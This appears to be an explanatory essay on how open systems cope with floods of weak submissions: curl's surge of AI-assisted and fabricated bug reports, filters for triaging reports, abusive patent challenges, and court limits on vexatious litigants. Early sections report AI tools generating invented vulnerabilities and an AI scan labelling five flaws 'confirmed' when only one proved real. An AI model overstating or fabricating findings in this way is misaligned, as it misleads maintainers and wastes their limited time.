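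The curl team expected a flood of reports when it reopened submissions on August 3. The first arrived after 30 minutes, but only seven came that week, one of them a real, low-severity vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. That matched the spring rate of one a day. If the spring rates had continued through the 33-day closure, curl would have received about 33 more reports, including five real vulnerabilities. Some of the people who would have sent them may have waited longer or given up. By early September there was a long queue of reports again, mostly from the security company Aisle, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*.

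The closure was also lucky in its timing. On September 15, a researcher at Anthropic reported the serious flaw that led curl to bring its October release forward. If the researcher had found it on July 1, the report would have had to wait a month. The flaw could have let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file, though this would have been extremely difficult in practice. The team confirmed it within hours (Stenberg, *A UAF turned RCE*, 2026).

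curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, breaking the record set in June. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg, almost as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years. In April, he had expected about 50 for the whole year.

### Did ending the rewards get rid of the fake reports?

The February drop in reports proves little, because curl changed platforms at the same time. But in March, curl moved reporting back to HackerOne without offering rewards and received more reports than ever, so people evidently did not need the money to look for flaws in curl.

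The accurate reports almost certainly came from better AI tools. While the bounty was still running, reporters had used such tools to find all three vulnerabilities that curl was then waiting to publish, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. In an informal poll by Stenberg in April 2026, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend, and curl's decision to stop paying cannot have caused it in those projects.

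It is less clear why the fake reports disappeared. Stenberg suspected that the rewards had attracted them, but according to HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects that paid rewards, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase over the same four quarters, so rewards alone were not enough to cause a flood. curl may have been a more tempting target because it is famous, or because it is written in C, where buffer overflows are common enough that a false report of one sounds plausible.

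The Node.js project, which develops software for running JavaScript outside a web browser, received more than 30 reports between December 15 and January 15, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*. The usual number is six or seven a month, according to NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js’ New Signal Requirement for Security Reports*. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports the project, described all of the roughly 30 reports as invalid, while NodeSource, a company that sells Node.js services, said only that many were. Node.js was still paying rewards at the time, so the surge fits the theory that money attracts bad reports.

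But if rewards were the main cause, programmes that still pay should still be full of fakes. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* reports that the share of useful submissions on its platform was improving in the third quarter of 2026, even though that was the busiest quarter on record. HackerOne has an interest in saying so, and it had also made reports harder to submit. Still, better tools seem the most likely main explanation. Many people who sent invented reports probably believed their chatbot's output, and would have sent fewer once chatbots made fewer mistakes. Ending the rewards probably also helped, by driving away people who did not care whether their reports were true.

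### Why accurate reports can take more work

The team can close a false report once it has shown that the flaw does not exist. For a real one, it must judge the severity, write a fix, work out which versions are affected and publish an advisory. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg describes spending almost every working day on these tasks and says his wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

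A rough calculation shows how much extra work better reports can create. Suppose the team spends 12 hours on a report of a vulnerability, 5 on a report of an ordinary bug and 2 on a report that is neither. For every 100 reports in 2025, curl received about 200 in the spring of 2026. Stenberg puts the share of ordinary bugs at about 43% for most of 2026. The table uses 19% for 2025, the figure for the years up to October 2024, because 2025 has no matching figure.

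| | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Vulnerabilities | 5 | 31 |
| Ordinary bugs | 19 | 86 |
| Neither | 76 | 83 |
| Hours of work | 307 | 968 |

The number of reports doubles, and the work of handling them triples. Reports that find nothing make up a smaller share of the total, but there are no fewer of them. These reports are rarely made up now. They may instead describe behaviour that the documentation already warns about, or repeat what someone else found with the same tool.

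Real flaws are also becoming less important on average. AI tools try combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use and report the result as a vulnerability. Publishing even a trivial one makes work for security teams around the world, who have to decide whether to update their copies of curl. In May 2026 the project received a scan by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding flaws. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that after several hours of work, the curl team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity.

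Accurate reports are still more useful than fake ones, because each real flaw the team fixes makes curl safer. But if the maintainers have no free time, another accurate report doesn't help until someone can act on it.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The Internet Bug Bounty, which paid most of curl's rewards, had this problem on a larger scale. Software companies fund it to reward people who find flaws in open-source software. It had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to an InfoWorld article quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. It stopped accepting submissions on March 27, 2026. HackerOne (2026), which runs the programme, said this was because AI had led to more discoveries than open-source projects could fix.

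Its rules had allowed a reporter to claim a reward only after the project's maintainers had confirmed the flaw, fixed it and published an advisory. This kept the fund from paying for invented flaws, but the maintainers still had to examine every report. curl's flood of fake reports happened under these rules.

The programme gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project. If a finder received $500 for a low-severity flaw, the project received $125, or about $10 an hour for 12 hours of work.

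The pause also ended Node.js's rewards because the project has no budget of its own for them, but it still accepts reports, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Google stopped accepting AI reports in March, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). In October, Stenberg wrote that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months had involved AI to some extent, so a ban on AI there would now amount to refusing all reports.

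This bottleneck remains even when an AI company does the searching. Anthropic's scanning service suggested fixes for several of the problems it reported to curl in November. Some of these fixes needed almost no changes, but Stenberg said that more often someone on the curl team had to work through a long report and write the fix. Because the confirmed vulnerabilities were all minor, he said curl might reconsider taking part if this continued.

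An unfixed flaw is more dangerous when the tools that found it are widely available, because attackers can run the same scans without the work of writing an advisory.

### Deciding who may report

Node.js responded to its surge by requiring a Signal score of at least 1.0 on HackerOne. Signal is the average reputation a person has earned per report. Node.js said at first that newer researchers could still take part, but on February 19 it stopped accepting reports through HackerOne from new researchers without a score. They now have to contact the project's security team through a chat service.

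curl's records show what such a rule could cost. Its first 69 rewards went to 27 people, so 27 of the rewarded reports (39%) came from someone whom curl had never paid before. A rule that admitted only people with a paid report to curl would have excluded all of them, including Sintonen. HackerOne's score is less restrictive because it counts reports to other projects too, but a student who finds a serious flaw on the first attempt still has no score. Nor does a good score guarantee a good report, as the false buffer overflow of 2023 showed.

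HackerOne now also requires people to verify their identity before they can submit to bounty programmes. This makes it harder to return under a new name after a ban, but it also discourages people who need to stay anonymous, and many of curl's reporters use pseudonyms.

An entrance fee would work without any record of past behaviour. Stenberg has so far rejected the idea for curl because handling international payments and refunds would create more work, and the fee would deter some people with real findings.

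### Asking for proof

Projects can also judge the report instead of the person. Stenberg's *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026) asks every reporter to provide a reproducer, a script or small program that triggers the reported flaw, because the team otherwise has to write one. Anyone who runs a reproducer for an invented crash will see that nothing crashes.

Writing a reproducer used to take considerable skill, so requiring one would have kept out many careless reporters. Now, as Stenberg notes, it takes "a prompt or two". Requiring a reproducer still exposes fabrications, but it no longer limits the number of reports. A reproducer also does not show that a bug is a security problem. Anthropic's scanning service sent reproducers, yet the curl team classified only five of its 45 reports as vulnerabilities. A strict requirement would also exclude people who find a flaw by reading the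 code but cannot trigger it, perhaps because it depends on rare hardware or exact timing.

Asking for a fix instead lets computers do more of the checking. In January 2026, curl had no trouble with bad code contributions, because about 200 automated jobs tested each one before a human looked at it. But by October, AI-assisted contributions had increased sharply, and some contributors did not seem to understand what they had submitted. The project now allows each person only two open contributions at a time, according to Stenberg.

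curl has also narrowed what counts as a vulnerability. curl's disclosure policy excludes small memory leaks, most crashes caused by a malicious server, and minor flaws that affect only releases more than three years old. Such a list treats newcomers and experts alike, and reporters can consult it before they write anything. The risk is that it excludes a type of flaw that later turns out to matter.

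### How many real reports does a filter discard?

HackerOne has started using AI agents to close clear-cut reports automatically. Even an accurate filter will close some valid reports, and how many depends on what people submit.

Suppose a filter passes 90% of real reports and rejects 90% of worthless ones. A project receives 1,000 reports, and each takes 3 hours to review. If 5% are real, the filter passes 45 of the 50 real reports and 95 of the 950 worthless ones. The team then has 140 reports to review instead of 1,000, and almost a third of them are real. The filter has discarded five real reports and saved 2,580 hours of review, or 516 hours for each real report lost.

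| Share of reports that are real | Left to review | Real reports discarded | Hours saved per real report discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 140 | 5 | 516 |
| 15% | 220 | 15 | 156 |
| 58% | 564 | 58 | 23 |

The first two rows correspond to curl's confirmed rates in 2025 and the spring of 2026. The third also counts ordinary bugs as real. A filter that made sense during the flood of fake reports may therefore not be worth using once the reports improve, even if its accuracy hasn't changed. The project could then switch to a more cautious filter, one that passes 99% of real reports but rejects only half of the worthless ones. If 58% of reports were real, this filter would discard about six real reports instead of 58. It would still save about 650 hours, half as many as the stricter filter.

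The discarded reports may include serious ones. Three of the 73 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed by October 2024 were of high severity. If the filter is equally likely to discard a vulnerability whatever its severity, there is a 47% chance that 15 discarded vulnerabilities include at least one of high severity. The team would find out only if it reviewed a sample of the rejected reports or someone reported the flaw again.

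Letting people appeal would rescue some of these reports, but appeals create work too. In late 2025, someone reported that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address beginning with a dot. The team fixed the bug but didn't count it as a vulnerability because they considered an attack too unlikely. The reporter took the case to MITRE, the organization that decides disputes about the CVE catalogue. Stenberg recounts in *a CVE dispute* (2026) that MITRE asked the team for its reasons in February, May and June 2026, and got essentially the same answer each time. MITRE agreed with the team on June 24, more than six months after the fix.

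## How are weak patents and patent challenges used to extract money?

A company that ignores a patent lawsuit loses it, so even a worthless claim can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to fight, whereas a software project can close a worthless bug report after a few hours' work. Some patent owners exploit this expense to collect payments on patents that would probably fail in court. Since 2012 the US Patent Office has offered a cheaper way to get such patents cancelled, and some challengers have used it to extract money from patent owners.

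### Settling for less than a defence costs

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. Examiners sometimes grant patents on things that were already known or obvious. A court can later declare such a patent invalid, but someone has to pay to challenge it.

Some firms make no products and earn their money from licence fees and settlements on patents they buy. Cohen, Gurun and Kominers (2019) point out in *Patent Trolls* that lawsuits cost these firms less than the companies they sue, because they have few documents to hand over before trial, while the company they sue may have many.

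AIPLA's *Report of the Economic Survey 2025* (2025), a survey of American patent lawyers, gives the median costs of defending against such a firm when less than $1 million is at stake: $35,000 for the opening stage, $200,000 through the judge's decision on what the patent's wording covers, and $550,000 through trial and appeal. Only 22 lawyers answered these questions, and their average for a full defence was much higher, at $876,300.

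Suppose a patent firm threatens to sue a small software company for $500,000 but offers to settle for $100,000. The patent has a 10% chance of holding up in court. Fighting to the end would cost the company $550,000 in fees plus, on average, $50,000 in damages. Even if the firm gave up halfway, the company would have spent about $200,000. Settling is cheaper in either case, as in the nuisance-suit models. If the firm makes the same offer to 50 companies and 40 accept, it collects $4 million.

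A company that got the patent declared invalid would protect all 50, but it would bear the cost alone. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to challenge the patent.

Some firms demand money without suing. MPHJ Technology Investments sent letters to more than 16,000 small businesses, accusing them of infringing its patents by scanning documents to email, and typically asked for about $1,000 per employee. The Federal Trade Commission's case against MPHJ was about letters threatening lawsuits that the firm was not preparing to file, although Cohen and colleagues write that it sued these businesses.

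### Whom do these firms sue?

Cohen and colleagues studied 21,300 lawsuits filed between 2005 and 2015 by non-practicing entities, which own patents but make no products from them. They linked the suits against publicly traded companies to the companies' accounts. In an average year, non-practicing entities sued 8.6% of the publicly traded companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's cash raised its chance of being sued by 7.4 percentage points, nearly doubling the average chance.

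Cash from unrelated parts of the business predicted patent lawsuits almost as well as cash from the part accused of infringement. Cash did not similarly predict patent lawsuits between companies that make products, or lawsuits over contracts, injuries or employment. A company that was busy with other litigation was about 19% more likely to face a patent suit.

This doesn't prove the claims were bad, since anyone with a good claim would also rather sue a company that can pay. But if that were the whole explanation, other plaintiffs should do the same, and they don't.

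The study also compares research spending in the two years before and after a lawsuit. Companies that settled or lost spent less on research afterwards, relative to their assets, than companies that won or had the case dismissed. The gap was 1.73% of assets, about a fifth of the average research budget. Before the lawsuits, research spending in the two groups had moved in parallel. Cohen and colleagues concede that the companies that paid may have differed in other ways, such as already having weaker research programmes.

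They found no such drop after companies lost to competitors that make products. But that result uses only 209 observations, while the main result uses 2,462, and its margin of error is about 6 percentage points. A drop of 1.73 points could easily have gone undetected, so the study cannot show that the harm comes only from losing to firms without products.

### What is the total cost, and who benefits?

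James Bessen and Michael Meurer produced the best-known estimate, that claims by non-practicing entities cost American companies $29 billion in 2011. David Schwartz and Jay Kesan replied that the companies surveyed were not a random sample, and that much of the total consisted of settlements and licence fees, which transfer money that was in some cases owed. The objection about transfers is sound, but lawyers' fees and engineers' lost time are still costs.

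Defenders say these firms let small inventors enforce their rights. An inventor who cannot spend half a million dollars on a lawsuit cannot stop a large company from copying an invention. A firm that buys the patent gives the inventor money and makes copying riskier for everyone. Cohen and colleagues could not measure that deterrent effect, but they found that small inventors who sued on their own behalf did not target cash-rich companies. Large firms with big patent collections accounted for most of that targeting.

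How much money reaches inventors is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues cite an estimate that inventors receive 5 cents for every dollar companies pay in damages, but Bessen and Meurer helped produce that estimate too. Cohen and colleagues also found no increase in innovation by small inventors in the technologies with the most lawsuits.

The usual name for these firms, "patent trolls", is contested because it implies that their business model proves bad faith. Universities also license patents without making products, and manufacturers sometimes sue over bad patents. Peter Detkin popularized the term while working as a lawyer at Intel, then helped run Intellectual Ventures, a patent-buying company that critics call a troll.

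### Making bad claims more expensive

American courts can order the loser of an "exceptional" patent case to pay the winner's legal fees. Until 2014, a defendant usually had to prove that the suit was both baseless and brought in bad faith. That year, the Supreme Court ruled in *Octane Fitness v. ICON Health & Fitness* that a case is exceptional if it stands out for its weakness or for the unreasonable way a party litigated it.

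Judges awarded fees more often after the ruling, but it did not end the lawsuits. In 2015, non-practicing entities sued 11.25% of publicly traded companies, more than the average for the decade. A defendant can recover fees only if it wins, and most cases settle. In the $100,000 example, if judges awarded fees in a quarter of the cases the company wins, the company would recover about $124,000 on average, and fighting would still cost it about $476,000.

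A rule that the loser always pays the winner's legal costs would normally deter suits over weak patents, as in the nuisance-suit models. But a firm can put each patent in a separate company with no other assets, and then a defendant who wins may be unable to collect.

Vermont passed the first state law against abusive patent demand letters in 2013, and most states have followed. Under Vermont's law, a letter's failure to identify the patent or explain how the recipient infringes it can count as evidence of bad faith. If a court finds it reasonably likely that the sender acted in bad faith, the court can require a bond of up to $250,000. A federal judge used Idaho's law to require an $8 million bond in a dispute between the chipmaker Micron and the patent firm Longhorn IP.

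Federal law limits these statutes. Patent owners have a right to tell people about their patents, so the courts allow a state to punish only claims that are objectively baseless and made in bad faith. A state might therefore be unable to punish claims based on the patent with a 10% chance in the example. Cohen and colleagues report a widespread belief that the new laws helped reduce the number of demand letters, but nobody has comprehensive data because the letters are private.

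### Asking the office to cancel a patent

Inter partes review lets almost anyone except the owner ask the US Patent Office to cancel a patent that it has already granted. The petitioner does not need to have been sued or to make a competing product. The challenge can rely only on earlier patents and printed publications, and has to show that the invention was not new or was obvious. It works like this:

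1. The petitioner pays $23,750 to file, and another $28,125 if the review goes ahead. A challenge to more than 20 of the patent's claims costs extra.
2. The owner has three months to respond, and the office then has three months to decide whether to open a review, a step called institution. The petitioner must show a reasonable likelihood of defeating at least one claim.
3. Judges at the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board normally rule within a year of institution.

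A company that has been sued for infringement must file its petition within a year of receiving the complaint. The petitioner only has to show that a claim is more likely than not invalid, whereas a court requires clear and convincing evidence.

According to AIPLA, a review of an electronics or computer patent costs a median of $355,000 up to the Board's hearing. The office's fees bring the total to about $407,000. That is about four times the $100,000 settlement in the example, but five of the companies could split the cost and pay about $81,000 each.

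Of the lawyers AIPLA surveyed, 43% said that filing a petition costs about as much as defending against one, and another 38% said that filing costs more. A petition is therefore a poor way to grief a patent owner through legal bills alone. But the owner also risks losing the patent, which may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Because the petitioner can settle and withdraw, it may be able to charge the owner for doing so.

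### Betting against a drug company

Petitioners can also make money outside the review. In 2015 the hedge-fund manager Kyle Bass set up the Coalition for Affordable Drugs with Erich Spangenberg, who had built a career on asserting patents. The coalition challenged drug patents while Bass's fund bet that the companies' shares would fall. Bass said the challenges would also lower drug prices by removing weak patents.

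The coalition filed more than 30 petitions in 2015. The first, in February, concerned Ampyra, a drug made by Acorda Therapeutics that helps people with multiple sclerosis walk. Acorda's shares fell by about 10% the day it was filed. A fund that had bet $20 million against a company would make $2 million from a 10% fall. If the petition cost $400,000, the ulterior factor (gains outside the system divided by losses inside it) would be 5, even if the petition failed.

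The drug company Celgene asked the Board to penalize the coalition for abuse of process. It alleged that people behind the coalition had earlier threatened to file for review unless Celgene met their demands. The Board refused in September 2015. It reasoned that almost everyone involved in patents wants to make a profit, that betting against shares is legal, and that Congress had not limited review requests to competitors.

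Some of the petitions had merit. In 2016 the Board ruled against Celgene's patents on a system for the safe distribution of dangerous drugs, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2019. The Board declined to review the coalition's first petitions against Acorda. It later accepted new ones but upheld all four patents in March 2017. Later that month, a federal court in Delaware ruled the same four patents invalid in a case involving generic drug makers.

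### Selling both outcomes

OpenSky Industries had a different plan, involving a dispute between Intel and VLSI Technology, a company that owned chip patents but made no chips. In March 2021 a Texas jury ordered Intel to pay VLSI $2.18 billion, including $675 million for one patent. The Board had earlier refused Intel's request to review the patents, mainly because the trial was approaching.

Less than two months after the verdict, someone founded OpenSky. It had no products, and VLSI had not accused it of anything. In June it filed a petition that copied much of Intel's, including statements by Intel's expert, whom OpenSky had not hired. The Board opened a review of the $675 million patent in December, and Intel joined the case.

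OpenSky then asked Intel to pay for its work on the case, and offered to help VLSI defeat the petition in exchange for payment. Under one proposal, OpenSky would not pay the expert to appear for questioning, which would have undermined its own evidence. The office's fees for a review were then $41,500, while even a 1% chance of losing the $675 million would have cost VLSI $6.75 million on average.

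In October 2022 the office's director, Kathi Vidal, ruled that OpenSky had abused the process. Ending the review would have protected a patent that might be invalid, so she put Intel in charge of the challenge and asked the Board whether the original petition had compelling merit. The Board found that it did. Vidal removed OpenSky from the case and ordered it to pay about $413,000 of VLSI's legal fees. In May 2023 the Board ruled the challenged claims invalid.

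OpenSky was right about the patent, but if VLSI had paid, OpenSky would have sabotaged its own valid challenge and left other companies at risk of being sued over the patent. The coalition's bets were less harmful in this respect, because the fund had no reason to lose on purpose. But the fund could profit even from a bad petition if the filing alone frightened investors.

### The case against repeated challenges

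Since 2025, the office has been concerned mainly with repeated challenges to the same patent. The Board had been refusing some repeat petitions since 2017. The office's proposed rule, *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (Federal Register, 2025), reports that 54% of all petitions challenged a patent that faced more than one petition. That share has fallen since 2019 but remains above 45%.

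A small patent owner may have to pay for a separate defence against each new petitioner. C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026) points out that a victory binds only the losing petitioner and its associates. C4IP, which campaigns for stronger patents, quotes a 2008 warning from senators that large manufacturers might drag small owners into such proceedings until their money ran out.

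However, the 54% does not measure harassment. A firm that sues ten companies over one patent may face several petitions, each from a company defending itself. The office also limits petition length, so one challenger may need two petitions to cover a long patent.

The office also argues that a patent with a 70% chance of surviving one review has only a 49% chance of surviving two (0.7 × 0.7). This assumes that the outcomes of the reviews are independent. If 70 patents in 100 are sound and always survive, while the other 30 are bad and fail the first review, a second review cancels nothing more and the average chance of surviving both is still 70%. The real figure is probably between 49% and 70%. The Acorda patents show that two sets of judges can disagree about the same patents within weeks.

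### How access narrowed in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the office's acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, began deciding whether to refuse petitions before any judge looked at their merits. One new ground for refusal was "settled expectations", the idea that the owner of an older patent should be able to rely on it. John Squires became director in September and in October took over all decisions on whether to start a review, usually announcing them without detailed reasons. He argued that judges who chose their own cases might seem to be "filling [their] own docket", as Carrano, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report in *PTAB Announces New Institution Policy, and Proposes Rule Barring Parallel Challenges*.

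Morgan Lewis' *From Stewart to Squires* (2026) describes further restrictions that followed, including stricter rules on disclosing who is behind a petition and a ban on petitions backed by foreign governments. Since March 2026 the director has also considered whether the products in dispute are made in the United States and whether the petitioner is a small business. Some policies favour challengers, such as those whose petitions expose an examiner's mistake. Several companies unsuccessfully asked the federal appeals court that hears patent cases to intervene.

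Under Squires, the office opened reviews for 25.9% of petitions, down from 58% to 68% a year between 2021 and 2024, according to Kass (2026), in *Squires' Institution Flips Are Increasing Uncertainty At PTAB*. The office received 51 petitions in the first three months of 2026, compared with 135 in December 2024 alone. Squires also reversed 24 decisions that had allowed reviews to proceed, often because the challenger had interpreted the patent differently in court. In the third quarter of 2026, filings were still more than 75% below any earlier year, according to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report*.

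Preparing and filing a petition against a computer patent costs about $174,000, including the office's initial fee. If the office opens a review for 63% of petitions, petitioners spend about $276,000 on filings per review, and if it opens one for only 25.9%, they spend about $671,000. Five companies sharing the higher cost would pay $134,000 each, so each would do better to accept the $100,000 settlement.

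On November 16, 2026, the Board's judges regained the power to decide on the merits whether to institute a review, as Quinn (2026) reports in *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges*. The share of petitions that lead to a review may not rise much if the director keeps refusing petitions for other reasons.

### Do the limits protect bad patents?

The proposed rule would go further than the current policies. According to Carrano and colleagues, it would generally bar a review of any patent claim that had survived an earlier challenge, even one brought by an unrelated party. Petitioners would also have to give up arguing in court that the invention was obvious or not new. The proposal drew more than 11,000 comments and was still not final in mid-October 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes*). White House officials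 have held dozens of meetings with groups on both sides, according to Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands*.

Under such a rule, a company sued in 2027 could lose access to review because someone else had argued badly in 2024, and new evidence would not be enough to reopen the question. A patent owner could arrange for a friend to bring a weak challenge and lose. The office anticipated this problem. According to WilmerHale's *USPTO’s Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Institution of IPR Proceedings* (2025), the director could make an exception if the earlier challenge was brought in bad faith, for instance to block later ones. But the new challenger would have to convince the director of the bad faith, and OpenSky's dealings came to light only because VLSI reported them.

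In a court brief quoted in *All Quiet on the PTAB Front*, Vidal, now in private practice, argued that the settled-expectations policy protects "the very patents most likely to be invalid". By shielding older patents, the policy also helps non-practicing entities, the firms most often accused of nuisance suits. Cohen and colleagues found that the patents these firms assert tend to be broader and closer to expiry than those of companies that make products.

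Challengers can still argue invalidity in court, where the standard of proof is higher, or request an ex parte reexamination, in which the office reviews the patent again without the challenger's involvement after filing. Reexamination requests reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, according to Unified Patents, which challenges patents on behalf of member companies, so some of the missing petitions have probably been replaced by these requests. Unified Patents also cites a study that credits inter partes review with more than $5 billion in direct savings between 2014 and 2024.

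Patent lawsuits rose by 20% in 2025, according to JD Supra's *Patent Trolls*. The restrictions may have contributed by making weak patents safer to assert, but they began only that spring, and the total includes suits over good patents too.

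## How do courts restrain people who sue again and again?

Courts have much less freedom to turn people away than the US Patent Office, which can refuse most challenges, or the curl project, which could close its inbox for a month. The US First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, which includes the right to sue, and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing in civil disputes. Courts therefore usually deal with repeated hopeless lawsuits by restricting the person who files them. But in 1996 Congress made it harder for every prisoner in the United States to sue, and the statistics since then are the best evidence of what a general barrier does.

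### Why courts stay open

Americans have had the right to represent themselves in federal court since 1789 (Shah and Levy 2026, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*). Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, but a court can waive the fee for people who cannot afford it. Judges must also give people without lawyers a charitable reading and overlook their technical mistakes. These rules help people with a good claim and no money, but they also make a bad claim cheap to file and slow to reject.

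Courts have an advantage over most other open systems because plaintiffs normally have to sue under their legal names, which makes a Sybil attack difficult and a restriction on one person hard to evade.

### California counts lost cases

"Vexatious" is the legal term for repeated meritless filing that harasses or burdens others. Under § 391 of the California Code of Civil Procedure, people become vexatious litigants if, within seven years, they bring at least five cases without a lawyer, excluding small claims, and either lose them or leave them pending for two years without good reason. The label can also apply to people who repeatedly relitigate a case they have lost or repeatedly file meritless motions. Since 2023, a single meritless lawsuit can be enough if someone under a domestic-violence restraining order uses it to harass the person the order protects.

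The five-case rule counts defeats, whether or not the cases were frivolous. Suppose someone brings six honest lawsuits in seven years, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance of losing at least five of them is about 66%. An honest but unlucky litigant can therefore meet the definition, though judges can still decline to restrict them.

The label has two main consequences. A defendant can ask the court to make the plaintiff post a bond as security for the defendant's legal expenses. The court will agree if the plaintiff has no reasonable chance of winning. The court can also make a prefiling order under § 391.7, which forbids the person to start any new case in California's courts without a lawyer unless the presiding judge gives permission. The judge allows the case only if it seems to have merit and does not seem intended to harass or delay. The order does not expire, but the person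 can ask the court to lift it if circumstances have changed. If the court refuses, they must wait a year to ask again.

### Federal orders have no fixed threshold

Federal judges can make similar orders, but no statute sets the number of cases that justifies one. The appeals court for the western states set out a widely used test in *De Long v. Hennessey* (1990). The judge must warn the litigant and allow a response, list the filings that justify the order, find that they were frivolous or harassing, and restrict the litigant no more than the problem requires.

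In October 2026, Sharon Gleason, a federal judge in Alaska, moved to restrict filings by a plaintiff who had brought 71 lawsuits in a year, according to Alaska News' *Federal judge moves to restrict filings by plaintiff who brought 71 lawsuits* (2026). The defendants included the US Air Force and the state's governor. Without a fee waiver, 71 federal lawsuits would cost $28,755 to file.

### Three grades of order in England and Wales

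When an English judge rejects a claim or application that is "totally without merit", the judge must say so in the ruling and consider making a civil restraint order. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 3C* provides for three kinds of these orders.

| Order | When a judge can make it | What then needs permission | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | After two or more totally meritless applications | Further applications in the same case | Normally until the case ends |
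| Extended | After persistent meritless claims or applications | Anything connected with the case | Up to three years |
| General | If the person persists and an extended order would not be enough | Any claim or application in the courts that the order covers | Up to three years |

The rules do not define "persistently", but the parties in *JL Homes Ltd v Mortgage Express and others*, published by Estates Gazette, agreed that it requires at least three claims or applications. Judges can renew extended and general orders any number of times, for up to three years each time.

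The English test protects unlucky litigants better than California's does. Someone who loses six reasonable cases cannot be restrained under the English test, because a judge has to find that particular filings had no merit at all.

To get permission, the person must first tell the other side what the application is about and allow seven days for a response. A judge then decides without a hearing. If the person files without permission, the claim fails automatically and the other side does not have to answer it, which removes most of the nuisance value of suing.

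The person can still ask the judge for permission again and again. If these requests are repeatedly meritless, the court can direct that the next refusal will be final, with no appeal unless the judge who made it allows one.

The Court of Protection, which makes decisions for people who lack mental capacity, has had the same three grades of order since 2017. One argument for these orders is that they save the court time and money and free the local authority to deal with people who have genuine grievances (Kitzinger, 2026).

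### Punishing a filing instead of restricting a person

Rule 11, the federal rule on baseless filings, applies to each document separately. Anyone who signs a court paper, whether or not they are a lawyer, certifies after reasonable inquiry that it has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments are not frivolous, and that its factual claims have or are likely to have evidence behind them. A judge can penalize a false certification, but only as much as needed to deter repetition.

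The rule is weak partly because judges are reluctant to use it. Also, since 1993, an opponent who wants sanctions has had to send the motion to the filer and wait 21 days before filing it with the court. If the filer withdraws the challenged paper in that time, the opponent can't file the motion. This saves the court work and lets honest people correct mistakes, but it also lets a nuisance plaintiff file a baseless claim, demand a settlement and withdraw without penalty if the defendant resists. Fines don't work against people who can't pay them, which is one reason courts need prefiling orders.

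Some plaintiffs sue to silence a critic, in what lawyers call strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs). A developer might sue a neighbour for defamation after the neighbour complains to the planning board. The complaint reports a possible error, and the lawsuit makes reporting it expensive.

Most American states have laws for dismissing suits over speech or petitioning on public issues early. In California, the defendant files a motion showing that the claim arises from protected activity of this kind. The plaintiff must then show a probability of winning, usually before gathering evidence from the other side. If the plaintiff fails, the case ends and the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees. This tests the claim before the defence becomes expensive. However, defendants can also misuse the procedure to delay a good lawsuit, because a defendant who loses the motion can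 appeal immediately, which halts the claim during the appeal.

### What happened when Congress restricted every prisoner

Prisoners brought about 40,000 federal lawsuits in 1995, nearly a fifth of all federal civil cases, and succeeded in fewer than 15%, according to Schlanger's *Inmate Litigation*. Many members of Congress concluded that most of these suits were frivolous. The Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996 introduced several barriers:

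- Prisoners must pay the filing fee, in instalments if they are poor, although courts can waive it for other poor people.
- After three dismissals because a case was frivolous, malicious or failed to state a valid claim, a prisoner must pay the whole fee in advance, unless in imminent danger of serious physical injury.
- Prisoners must complete the prison's own complaints procedure before they can sue.
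- The Act caps the legal fees that prisoners can recover when they win, and restricts damages for emotional harm without physical injury.

*Slamming the Courthouse Door* (Fenster and Schlanger, 2021) reports that prisoners earn between 14 and 63 cents an hour on average. At those wages, the $350 filing fee takes 556 to 2,500 hours to earn. The three-strikes rule also penalizes people who make legal mistakes in good faith, and strikes never expire.

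Prisoners' filings fell by 32%, from 38,262 in fiscal 1996 to 26,095 in 1997. Schlanger (2015), in *Trends in Prisoner Litigation, as the PLRA Enters Adulthood*, found that the rate fell from 24.6 lawsuits per 1,000 prisoners in 1995 to 10.2 in 2012. The suddenness of the drop leaves little doubt that the Act caused most of it, though the effect varied by state. Iowa's rate fell by 88%, while California's, already low, hardly changed.

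If the Act had mainly kept out bad cases, prisoners should have won a larger share of the cases that remained. The table's figures come from Schlanger (2021), in *Prison and Jail Civil Rights/Conditions Cases*. "Success" includes settlements and voluntary dismissals, which are often settlements too. The last column multiplies the success rate by the number of judgments that year.

| Fiscal year | Lawsuits filed | Success rate | Approximate number of successes |
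|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 39,053 | 13.8% | 5,400 |
| 2006 | 22,464 | 9.1% | 2,000 |
| 2012 | 22,636 | 11.1% | 2,500 |
| 2018 | 25,533 | 14.6% | 3,600 |
| 2020 | 26,162 | 12.8% | 3,200 |

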